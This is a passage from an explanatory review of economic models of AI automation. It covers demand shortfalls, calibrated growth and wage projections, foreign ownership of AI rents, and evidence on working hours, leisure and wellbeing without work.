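40 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.2) = 52.

The economy could produce much more than before, but it sells only about half as much.

Imas considers this outcome unlikely, partly because labour's share would have to fall so far, but a smaller fall is enough if fixed spending rises less. If fixed spending rises only to 40, output falls once labour's share drops below 57 percent. If it rises by half, the threshold is 33 percent, and if it more than doubles, output never falls. The result therefore depends mostly on how much more people want to buy as prices fall, which in turn depends on the new products that Imas expects AI to create.

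The example also assumes that owners' savings disappear. Normally, banks and financial markets lend savings to firms that want to invest. Imas therefore adds a third condition, that interest rates can't fall far enough for firms to use all the savings. In his extended example, investment is 15 percent of output before AI and would have to exceed 50 percent afterwards to keep output from falling.

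That would be an extraordinary rate for an economy with ordinary machines. But if machines can build machines, the return on investment could be very high, and owners might choose to invest half their income. Investment also counts as output, even if the owners only want to become richer. A collapse in demand is therefore more plausible if AI replaces many workers without making new investment very profitable than if full automation produces explosive growth.

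#### An AI slump

Even a much smaller change in income shares could cause a recession. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), workers spend everything they earn, while owners enjoy holding wealth and save a larger fraction of their income as they get richer. AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent. If the economy stays at full employment, output eventually rises by 10 percent.

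Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was. Out of an original output of 100, owners receive 40 and spend all of it on consumption and new machines. At an unchanged interest rate, they go on spending 40. Workers always spend exactly what they earn, so total spending matches total income only if owners' income is also 40. With owners now receiving 43 percent of output,

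output = 40 / 0.43 = 93.

Output falls by 7 percent instead of rising, and workers bear the entire loss. Their income drops from 60 to 53, while owners still receive 40. No single firm has a reason to prevent this, because each one cuts its own costs by automating. Together, though, they reduce their customers' incomes. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity.

If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Firms invest heavily in new machines, and workers' incomes fall at first but later rise. Once output reaches 110, workers receive 57 percent of it, or about 63, slightly more than they started with. In this model, whether workers gain or lose from AI therefore depends on monetary policy.

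The central bank could find it difficult to keep everyone employed. At first, automation lowers the wage at which firms will employ everyone. Because employers rarely cut pay in money terms, real wages have to fall through inflation, which the bank must accept. Later, owners' high saving pushes down the interest rate needed for full employment. If that rate falls below zero, the bank may be unable to cut its own rate far enough. The main simulation starts from a real return of 5.5 percent, which leaves plenty of room for cuts, but an economy with lower rates would have less. Employment subsidies could ease both problems by lowering firms' costs and raising workers' incomes.

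Fornaro and Wolf stress that they aren't predicting a slump, and call their numbers highly speculative. If AI also speeds up scientific discovery, people may expect higher incomes and spend more before those incomes arrive. By the same formula, output would halve if capital's share doubled to 80 percent, but that assumes the central bank never changes the real interest rate, even in a deep depression, and that governments don't respond.

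Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, reach a similar conclusion with a model that doesn't depend on owners saving more than workers. In their model, AI reduces firms' demand for labour in the short run, both when it replaces workers and when it makes them more productive. Because wages don't fall easily, unemployment rises unless the central bank supports spending. The model has two sectors, but the central bank can only raise spending across the whole economy, so it can't target the places where AI has cost people their jobs.

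## What calibrated simulations project, and who receives the gains

Economists calibrate a growth model by choosing parameter values that match measured facts, such as labour's share of income or how fast machines have improved, and then run the model forward to get a projection. For AI, the projections range from a productivity rise of less than 1 percent over a decade to infinite income before 2060. Several of these models also project how income divides between labour and capital, but few track who owns the capital.

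### Adding up cost savings

The simplest method uses a result called Hulten's theorem. When a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by the cost saving times the task's share of spending. Korinek and colleagues write this for AI as

productivity gain = labour's share × share of tasks AI affects × how often firms use it for them × saving per use.

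Productivity rises by 0.7 percent if labour's share is 60 percent, AI can help with 20 percent of tasks, firms use it a fifth of the time, and each use saves about 30 percent.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this method to AI in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti, he found that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, or less than 1 percent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent in total. The four factors multiply, so moderate disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the total.

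The method works well for small changes. It leaves out the machines investors add when AI makes capital more profitable, and any speed-up in research.

### Extending the history of automation

Jones and Tonetti first use a task-based model to work out how much of US productivity growth since 1950 came from automation. This requires knowing which tasks machines took over and when. No statistical agency records that, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic".

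Jones and Tonetti's main finding is that the gains from automation come from machines continuing to improve after they replace workers. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. But in the average private business, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same task, so 20 years after the switch the machine is about twice as good relative to a person as it was at first. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

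By one measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. That means firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent, because spending on automated tasks fell as machines got better at them.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, new ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation, output and research. In one scenario, machines keep improving as fast as they have in the average business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

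Jones presented the most recent results in a May 2026 talk. In the slow scenario, income per person is 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and about 15 percent above it by 2060. In the fast scenario, it is 3.2 times its trend level by 2040. The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.7 percent, more than twice the actual US rate, so it does not describe the current economy.

Labour's share depends on whether machines will eventually do the last few tasks, which the historical data can't show. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

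| The last tasks | Capital's share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | 0% | About 0.5% a year |
| Human tasks shrink towards zero but never disappear | Stays near today's level | Depends on the scenario |
| Machines eventually do everything | 100% | Explosive |

In the slow scenario, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years. Decades of growth data could therefore fail to show whether workers will end up with all of national income or none of it.

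The slow scenario also speeds up a great deal in the end. In the middle case, its long-run growth rate is

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ),

where Φ (phi) measures how strongly new ideas feed back into more research. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 and assume that population grows 1 percent a year, which implies growth of 19 percent a year in the distant future. With population growth of a third of a percent, it would be 6 percent.

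Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, so a small error in the 0.95 figure could change the result. Φ rises with capital's long-run share, which the March 2026 draft puts at 36 percent when the elasticity between tasks is 0.3. This looks like a slip, since the draft's formula gives 41 percent at that elasticity. With the other parameters unchanged, a 41 percent share would raise Φ to about 1.14, and growth would eventually explode even in the slow scenario. The formula does give 36 percent at an elasticity of 0.2, the value that the Bayesian Investor post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports for the model.

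### Letting investment set the pace

Jones and Tonetti treat AI like any other machine. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, model it separately in *GATE* (2025). *GATE* combines a model of how computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, a model of which tasks that AI can automate, and a growth model in which research raises productivity.

Investment links the three parts. Spending on computing power leads to more automation, which raises output and pays for further investment. Adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand quickly, slow this loop. Epoch AI has put the model online, where users can choose their own parameters and policies. The model allows much faster growth than Acemoglu's method because investment in computing power responds to how profitable AI is. Jones and Tonetti list it among the models that show how AI could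 lead to explosive growth.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues give the most detailed account of who gains. Their publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to Anthropic, an AI company with a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic effects. Their starting estimate of how many tasks AI affects also uses data on work done with Anthropic's Claude models, and one source for the savings per task is a study of Anthropic's staff.

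It's hard to see a consistent bias in the results, though. An earlier Anthropic study of Claude conversations implied that AI makes people almost five times as productive at the tasks they use it for, while the new model starts from gains of 35 to 57 percent. Charles Jones, who is known for his scepticism about rapid growth, is a co-author. The 2030 inputs are stated assumptions, and anyone can change them in the online model.

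The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, feels the effects indirectly. The three scenarios use these inputs for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
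| How often firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

By one estimate, AI affected 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026 and firms used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. The modest scenario requires that share to triple in three and a half years, and the extreme one requires a roughly twentyfold rise.

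| Result in 2030, relative to no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour's share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
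| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The average wage figure for the substantial scenario is slightly higher here than the 1.9 percent given earlier, because the full simulation also includes faster research and unemployment.

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent a year in 2030. Without AI, workers would receive 60 out of an output of 100. With AI, output is 132 and workers still receive about 60, so capital receives almost the whole gain. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs, so total wages barely change.

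Productivity alone would raise GDP by about 13 percent, which is less than half of the extra output. Most of the rest comes from a 56 percent larger capital stock, while higher unemployment lowers GDP by a few percent.

#### Office workers and everyone else

Workers outside the cognitive occupations gain because their tasks now limit output. As AI makes office work cheap, the economy needs more building, repairing and caring, and there are too few people to do it. Displaced office workers could fill the gap, but slowly. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find work switch between the two groups. The extreme scenario assumes that AI makes this switch about four times harder, since many people would be looking for jobs that don't exist yet. In that scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9 percent.

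Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or lose jobs depends on how quickly employers cut wages. In the main version, half of the gap between the actual wage and the wage at which everyone would be employed closes each year. If wages adjust immediately, cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than without AI, but only 2.6 percent are unemployed. If half the gap takes seven years to close, 24 percent are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn 2.8 percent more than without AI. Economists disagree about how quickly wages adjust. People who stay in a job rarely take a pay cut, while those who lose one and change occupation often do.

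### How fast investors can add machines

The elasticity of capital supply matters even more for the average wage. Korinek and colleagues use a value of 3 for their main results, but also run the model with other values.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme: capital stock | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
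| Extreme: yearly return after wear and tear | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Extreme: labour's share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |

AI's abilities and how widely firms use them are the same in every column. Only the supply of machines differs, and that changes the average worker's outcome from a 9 percent loss to a 30 percent gain.

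The substantial scenario shows why. AI raises productivity by about 3.1 percent, and wages and the rental price of capital divide that gain between them:

0.6 × wage growth + 0.4 × growth in the rental price = 3.1 percent.

When AI takes over a task, the firm needs machines to do it. At an elasticity of 3, the shortage of machines raises their rental price by 4.6 percent, which takes up 1.8 points of the gain and leaves enough for wages to rise by about 2 percent. At an elasticity of 1, the rental price rises by almost 10 percent. That costs 3.8 points, more than the whole gain, so wages fall.

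Wages are most at risk when AI replaces many workers but saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. To a first approximation, the average wage falls if the elasticity of capital supply is below

[ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − 0.5) − 0.1] / 0.6,

where ψ is the share of AI uses that replace the worker, ρ is the number of new human tasks per automated task, and a is the saving per use (in logarithms). With the substantial scenario's inputs, the threshold is 1.3. If each use saved only about 10 percent, it would be 8.6, far above the value of 3 that the authors assume. The need for machines would be almost the same, but there would be much less money to pay for them.

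In one such case, with an elasticity of 1 and very few new tasks or job moves, GDP rises by 7.2 percent while labour income falls by about 7 percent, a loss equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

#### Whether 3 is realistic

Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 3 by halving the value of about 6 implied by Moll and colleagues' long-run model. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing power, which companies can finance in world markets and build in a year or two.

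However, the required investment is very large. The capital stock in their model is worth 3.5 years of output, so making it 56 percent larger would take almost two extra years of output. Raising that in about three and a half years would take roughly half of GDP every year on top of normal investment, while Jones and Tonetti put total investment at 20 percent of GDP. Even the substantial scenario needs extra investment of about 13 percent of GDP a year. Foreign money could cover part of this, but an elasticity closer to 1 seems more plausible for such a short period, and it would make both GDP and wages lower than in the main results.

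The model leaves out another force that would hold wages down. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so investors would demand a higher return in an economy growing by 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues note that including this effect could raise the return on capital substantially. Caselli and Manning's argument implies that over a longer period the supply of capital would become more elastic and wages would recover, as long as production still needs people.

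### Who receives the capital income

Only a small part of the 81 percent rise in capital income in the extreme scenario is a windfall for people who already own shares. If output without AI is 100, capital income rises by about 32. Roughly 10 of this only replaces machines that wear out. About 6 goes to the owners of the capital that would have existed anyway, whose return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. The remaining 16 is the return on the additional machines, and it goes to whoever pays for them.

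Korinek and colleagues don't model who would invest in the new machines. If ordinary households invested through their pension funds, many people would share the income. If the rich invested, wealth would become more concentrated. If the money came from abroad, part of the increase in GDP would go to foreign investors rather than to the country's residents.

#### When the owner is abroad

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, by Leonard Wossnig of University College London, is about this last possibility. It uses an agent-based model, which simulates many individual households instead of one average household. The model also tracks every payment between households, firms, the government and the rest of the world, so that money leaving one account always arrives in another.

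In Wossnig's model, robots do routine work and AI does cognitive work. Robot owners earn a competitive return, but AI owners also collect a rent, because firms need a licence to use the AI. Wossnig sets this rent at about an eighth of output. The rent makes domestic owners richer in a country like the United States, where the AI companies are based, but goes abroad as a licence fee in a country like the United Kingdom.

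The foreign owner then uses the money to buy shares in the importing country's firms. If a country's capital is worth 3.5 years of output, a fee of an eighth of output is enough to buy 3.6 percent of that capital every year. Households that run short of cash also sell their shares to whoever has a surplus. Foreigners eventually own about 70 percent of the capital stock, including robots and factories unrelated to the original licence. If the fee grows with automation to between a quarter and a half of output, they end up owning nearly all of the capital stock.

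Wossnig warns that the right policy "depends decisively" on whether a country owns its AI or imports it. A closed-economy model can't show this difference, because every payment to capital stays in the country. The extreme scenario's 81 percent gain for capital could therefore be an inequality problem in America but a loss of national income in Britain.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The rent is an assumption. Wossnig calls the results with a constant rent a floor, but competition between AI companies could push the rent lower. The model also values shares at what the firm's equipment cost. If automation made the shares worth far more than that, the same fee would buy a smaller stake, and the domestic sellers would get a better price. Before any intervention, the model's Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.63, well below the 0.75 that Trammell and Patel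 give for the United States, so the model may understate inequality in a country that owns its AI.

### Why the projections differ

| | Acemoglu | Jones and Tonetti | *GATE* | Korinek and colleagues | *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 years | To 2060 (fast) or beyond 2100 (slow) | Transition to advanced AI | 2030 | Long run |
| Tasks automated | A few percent | 81% by 2023, then more as ideas improve machines | Depends on computing power and algorithms | 2%, 9% or 27% of human tasks | Follows a chosen schedule |
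| Robots | Left out | Not separate from other machines | – | Left out | Do routine work |
| Output | Productivity up less than 1% | In 2040, 4% above trend or 3.2 times trend | Varies with the user's settings | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% above the no-AI path | Limited by the remaining human tasks |
| Wages | Up less than 2% | Rise with output unless machines can do everything | – | Up 0.7%, 2.1% or 9.7% | – |
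| Labour's share | – | Roughly stable, or eventually 0% or 100% | – | 59%, 56% or 45% | Falls with automation |
| Ownership | Left out | Left out | – | Left out | Households, state and foreign owners |

Different inputs alone can produce most of the range in projections. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios use the same equations, yet their GDP gains differ by a factor of 20, mainly because they assume different rates of automation. Between mid-2026 and 2030, AI takes over about 0.4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year in the modest scenario, 2.4 percent in the substantial one and nearly 9 percent in the extreme one. Jones and Tonetti put the rate since 1950 at 1.7 percent a year. The two papers measure tasks differently, so the comparison is rough, but the extreme scenario clearly assumes a sharp break with history, unlike the modest one.

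Korinek and colleagues' model includes weak links, yet growth still reaches 15 percent a year when automation is fast enough. This result complicates a common explanation, given by Coey, that economists' forecasts differ from AI researchers' largely because economists believe in weak links.

Other differences do come from the structure of the models. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links calculation, displaced workers stay idle and the number of machines is fixed, and infinite productivity in all cognitive work adds less than a fifth to GDP. In the extreme scenario, AI does only half of cognitive work, at about twice the productivity, but GDP rises by a third because many displaced workers find other jobs and the capital stock grows by more than half.

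How a model treats research matters more over longer periods. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Research spending rises with GDP, but the model fixes AI's ability to automate tasks in advance, so new ideas don't improve it. The Institute therefore considers its estimate of this effect a lower bound. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas do speed up automation, which is why income can become infinite. Davidson and colleagues' six-year singularity also depends on feedback that the Institute's model leaves out.

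Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots. This makes the results look better for manual workers, whose 34 percent pay rise depends on machines being unable to do their jobs. If capable robots arrived early, these workers would face the same competition as office workers, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. The model also leaves out further improvements in the machines that firms already used before 2024. This makes the results look worse for workers, because in Jones and Tonetti's account such improvements have kept labour's share of income from falling much further.

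The scenarios also leave out financial crises and the fall in spending that could follow mass layoffs. Fornaro and Wolf show that such a fall could turn a productivity gain into a slump. In the scenarios, all workers within a group earn the same wage, and someone who changes occupation immediately earns as much as an experienced colleague. But displaced workers who find new jobs often take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, so people who have to switch would lose more than the averages suggest, even in the scenarios where total labour income rises.

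## Models and evidence on working hours and leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He expected so little work to be necessary by then that people could share it out in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. He thought they would do even that much mainly because most of them would be unhappy with nothing to do.

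Keynes was about right on living standards, at least for the United States. At 2 percent a year, output per person rises 6.7-fold in 96 years. But his forecast for working hours was far too low. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) finds that people with jobs work an average of 43 hours a week worldwide.

Keynes accepted that the desire to outdo other people might have no limit, but he expected everyone's other needs to be met soon, after which people would rather spend their energy on something other than earning. Trammell's examples of cars and smartphones suggest that this hasn't happened partly because people keep finding new things to buy.

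### How pay affects hours

Higher hourly pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. An hour off costs more in lost earnings, which is a reason to work longer (the substitution effect). But higher pay also makes people richer, and richer people usually want more free time as well as more goods (the income effect). Someone whose pay doubles from $20 to $40 an hour could keep working 40 hours a week and earn $1,600 instead of $800, or cut back to 30 hours and still earn $1,200.

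Which effect is stronger depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 and pay doubles, an hour of work brings in twice as many dollars, each worth half as much to the worker, so a person who lives on wages works the same hours. As pay rises, hours fall if γ is above 1 and increase if it is below 1.

Most macroeconomic models assume that the two effects cancel, because hours per working-age American have shown no trend since the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that this period is an exception. Across many countries and more than a century, hours have fallen by a little under 0.5 percent a year, which roughly halves them in 150 years. Even in the postwar US, hours per worker kept falling, but a larger share of people took jobs. Boppart and Krusell show that a stable set of preferences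 can explain the long decline if the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. Hours then follow

hours = constant × productivity^(−ν),

where ν (nu) is a little above zero. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year and hours fall by 0.4 percent, for example, ν is 0.2.

Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, estimate a value of about 0.15 from global data since 1800. Over that time, yearly hours per worker fell from about 3,200 to 2,100, while output per hour rose 24-fold. Output per person rose 15-fold. It would have risen 24-fold if people had kept their old hours, so they took more than a third of the possible gain as free time.

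That fall in hours took a very large rise in productivity. With ν at 0.15, the eightfold improvement Keynes imagined would shorten a 48-hour week to 35 hours. Getting from 40 hours to 15 would take a 690-fold rise in productivity, or a 135-fold rise if ν is 0.2. At 2 percent growth, this change would take 250 to 330 years. If AI raised hourly pay by 20 percent a year, it would take 27 to 36 years.

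### Whether people choose their hours individually

Gethin and Saez reject the idea that people work less because they are richer. Using surveys from 160 countries, they find that Americans aged 20 to 59 worked an average of about 30 hours a week in 1900 and work about the same now, counting people without jobs in the average. Men work less than they did and women do more paid work, and in many regions the two changes cancel out. Hours have fallen among the young and the old, and Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions.

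Governments also influence hours by regulating them. *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), an NBER summary of a study, reports that people in countries with the strictest workplace rules, such as France, work about 20 percent fewer hours than people in countries with none. Extra social spending equal to 1 percent of GDP is associated with a 2 to 3 percent drop in hours. These are correlations, and countries where people want more free time may also adopt stricter rules.

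Free time may have changed even though the 30-hour figure is stable, because Gethin and Saez count unpaid farm work but leave out cooking, cleaning and childcare. If a woman replaces 30 hours of housework with 30 hours in an office, her measured work rises by 30 hours and her free time doesn't change. Nobody can correct for this over the whole period because, as Andreescu and colleagues point out, there are no surveys of how people spent their time at home before 1960.

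Gethin and Saez also report that national income no longer predicts the hours worked by young and old people once they account for schooling and pensions. But a country has to be fairly rich to keep teenagers in school and pay for long retirements. If higher incomes lead voters to demand pensions, and pensions let people stop work, income is still part of the cause of their shorter hours.

Andreescu and colleagues take a position between the two. They find a steady long-run link between productivity and hours, but they call it a "political" elasticity. Most of the decline in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were gaining power and campaigning for shorter hours. On this view, higher productivity makes more leisure possible, but people still have to organise to get it. Winning shorter hours this way could be harder after full automation, because a strike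 has little force if machines can do the strikers' work.

In the 1990s, Americans worked much more than people in other countries, but about half of that gap has since closed. In *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026) compare several explanations using a model of how much people choose to work, and conclude that US hours fell after 2000 mainly because the government expanded health benefits for people without jobs.

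### Free time with and without capital

So far, most people have become richer through higher wages, which also raise the income they give up by taking an hour off. After full automation, much more of the economy's income would come from capital. People receive dividends whether or not they work, so dividends have an income effect on working hours but no substitution effect.

Consider someone who works 40 hours a week and owns no capital. Suppose γ is 1.5 and each additional hour of work is more tiring than the last, so that the person chooses hours to satisfy

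wage × (wage × hours + capital income)^(−1.5) = hours².

Hours are measured in units of a 40-hour week, and the original wage is set to 1. The left side of the equation is the value of what another hour's pay would buy, and the right side is the disutility of working that hour. Without capital income, a 1 percent rise in the wage cuts hours by 0.14 percent, close to the historical figure.

| Hourly wage | Capital income | Weekly hours | Consumption |
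|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 34 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 44 | 0.55 |

In the second and third rows, the person consumes about the same amount, but works 14 fewer hours when the extra money comes from capital. The fourth row is close to Keynes's forecast, even though the wage has halved. In the last row the wage has also halved, but the person owns nothing and has to work longer than before to make up part of the loss. The same economy could contain people in both of the last two situations.

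In the third row, each dollar of capital income reduces earnings by about 25 cents. That is within the wide range found in studies of lottery winners, which test how people respond to money they didn't work for. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite one study in which Swedish winners earned about 10 cents less per dollar of unearned income, and another in which American winners earned about 50 cents less.

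#### A model with owners and workers

The table takes wages and capital income as given. In a March 2026 draft, the economists Bond and Kremens model how the two develop together. The people in their model care about both consumption and leisure, and differ only in that holding capital costs workers more than it costs owners. How the workers fare depends on how fast automation proceeds.

If it is slow, workers gradually get more leisure and labour keeps a positive share of income. If it is fast, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

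Between these speeds, the economy has a second possible long-run outcome, in which workers are stuck with longer hours and lower wages. The last row of the table suggests how this could happen. Workers without capital respond to low pay by working more, and the extra labour helps keep pay low. Two economies with the same technology could therefore end up with very different amounts of leisure.

Bond and Kremens find that taxing capital income and redistributing it is better than limiting working hours. The example supports this. A 40-hour cap on the working week would give the person in the last row four more hours off but cut their consumption from 0.55 to 0.5. With a capital income of 2, the same person would choose a 16-hour week and consume four times the original 0.55.

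A cap on working hours could still help workers if it made labour scarce enough to raise wages, which was one of the things unions hoped for when they campaigned for shorter hours. But this works only while employers need human workers. In Restrepo's model, for example, a worker's long-run wage equals the cost of the compute that could do the same job, so a firm would respond to a cap by renting more compute at the same price.

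### Forty percent unemployment or a three-day week

If AI reduced the total amount of paid work by 40 percent, 60 percent of workers could keep full-time jobs while the rest had none, or everyone could work three days a week. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that both outcomes involve the same number of hours, though the first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful. He argues that the outcomes differ in how work and income are distributed, and that governments have more control over this distribution than over what AI can do. He suggests an AI dividend and more public holidays.

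Tabarrok's main evidence is that US working hours have already fallen, from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. People also live longer and spend more years in school and retirement, so work now takes up about 10 percent of a lifetime, compared with 30 percent in 1870.

But output per person rose about twentyfold over the same period, so people earned far more even as their working week got shorter. After full automation, hourly pay might not rise. At $25 an hour, a five-day week pays $1,000 and a three-day week pays $600. A worker who moved to three days would need higher hourly pay or a share of capital income to make up the missing $400.

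Most people also have to be able to do the remaining work. If AI takes over accounting but not nursing, former accountants can't each work two days of a nurse's week. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, many office workers are unemployed while other occupations are short of people. Employers may resist sharing work too, because training two part-time employees costs about twice as much as training one full-time employee.

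How quickly AI improves also affects working hours. In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI lets existing businesses immediately reduce the hours they hire, but new products and firms take years to develop and start hiring. If AI's efficiency improves suddenly, hired hours fall by 4.6 percent at once. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, they fall by at most a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. This temporary drop is closer to unemployment than to leisure because it results from firms hiring less.

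The recovery depends partly on an assumption about preferences. In the main version of their model, Esposito and Zhang set the preference parameter γ at 0.6, which makes people who live on wages work longer as pay rises. The long-run record suggests that γ is above 1, in which case people would want to use part of the gain to work less.

#### Who should stop working first

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* analyses how a society should allocate work as machines drive down its value. It concludes that people who produce little at work and don't enjoy it should stop first, because society loses least and they gain most. Sharing work equally therefore isn't necessarily best. If one person produces $100 an hour and loves the job while another produces $15 and hates it, a three-day week for both gives up some of the first person's output and still makes the second spend three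 days a week at a job they hate.

This plan also depends on people having income other than wages, from either widely spread ownership of capital or a basic income. Many current welfare systems instead require people with low productivity to work to receive support. Without capital or a basic income, the workers the plan would release first would be among the poorest people in the economy.

### What workers do with the time AI saves

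Workers already report small time savings from generative AI. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a study for the Bank of Korea, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. About 37 percent had used generative AI for work in the previous week. These users reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, the saving was 1.4 percent.

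Suh and Oh also asked workers how much their output had changed. The answers were almost uncorrelated with time saved (0.008), so workers who saved more time did not tend to report larger increases in output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly kept the saved time as on-the-job leisure, meaning breaks and idle time during the working day.

This fits the income effect, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, so breaks seem to account for less than half of the time saved. A zero correlation also doesn't show that average output stayed the same. And workers may find it hard to estimate how much AI changed their output.

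Time savings went with greater job satisfaction. Workers rated the change in their satisfaction on a scale from −5 to 5. An additional 10 percent of time saved went with a rating about 0.4 points higher, while a 10 percent larger gain in output went with one only 0.07 points higher. Workers apparently valued the free time more than the extra production, perhaps because their pay didn't depend on how much they produced.

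Some employers would like to use the time AI saves for more work rather than for leisure. In Lichtenberg (2026), *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet describes using AI to cut an eight-hour job to two hours and spending the other six on more work. The head of KPMG's US business also expects to handle more work, with more staff. An ethnographic study at UC Berkeley found that technology workers who used AI felt busier and less able to switch off.

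These accounts are compatible if workers can keep the time they save only while managers don't notice, since a quarter of an hour a day is easier to hide than six hours. Whether larger time savings become leisure would then depend on bargaining between workers and employers, as past reductions in the working week did.

### How people fare without work

Keynes anticipated the age of leisure with some dread. He wrote that people had spent thousands of years learning to strive, and that the idle rich of his time had mostly failed to find anything worth doing. Researchers now have much better evidence on people who don't work or don't need to. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf states.

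People who lose their jobs do badly, and lost income is only part of the reason. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79 percent more likely to die in that year, and their risk was still 11 percent higher 20 years later. Poor health is unlikely to have caused these job losses, because healthy and unhealthy workers alike lose their jobs when a plant closes. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, though their day-to-day mood is often about the same because they have more time for things they enjoy.

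Over 90 percent of retirees in large US surveys are satisfied with their lives, even though they don't work. In one study that followed people into retirement, about 70 percent had little change in wellbeing, and 25 percent felt worse for a while before recovering. But wellbeing falls among the 20 to 30 percent of retirees who feel they were forced out, much as it does among unemployed people.

Chan and colleagues conclude that it matters greatly whether people choose to stop working. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked for the money but wanted to be at home. The effect of choice is hard to isolate, though, since people may leave work voluntarily because they are healthy, have savings and know what they want to do next. The studies adjust for health and income, but researchers can't randomly assign people to retire willingly.

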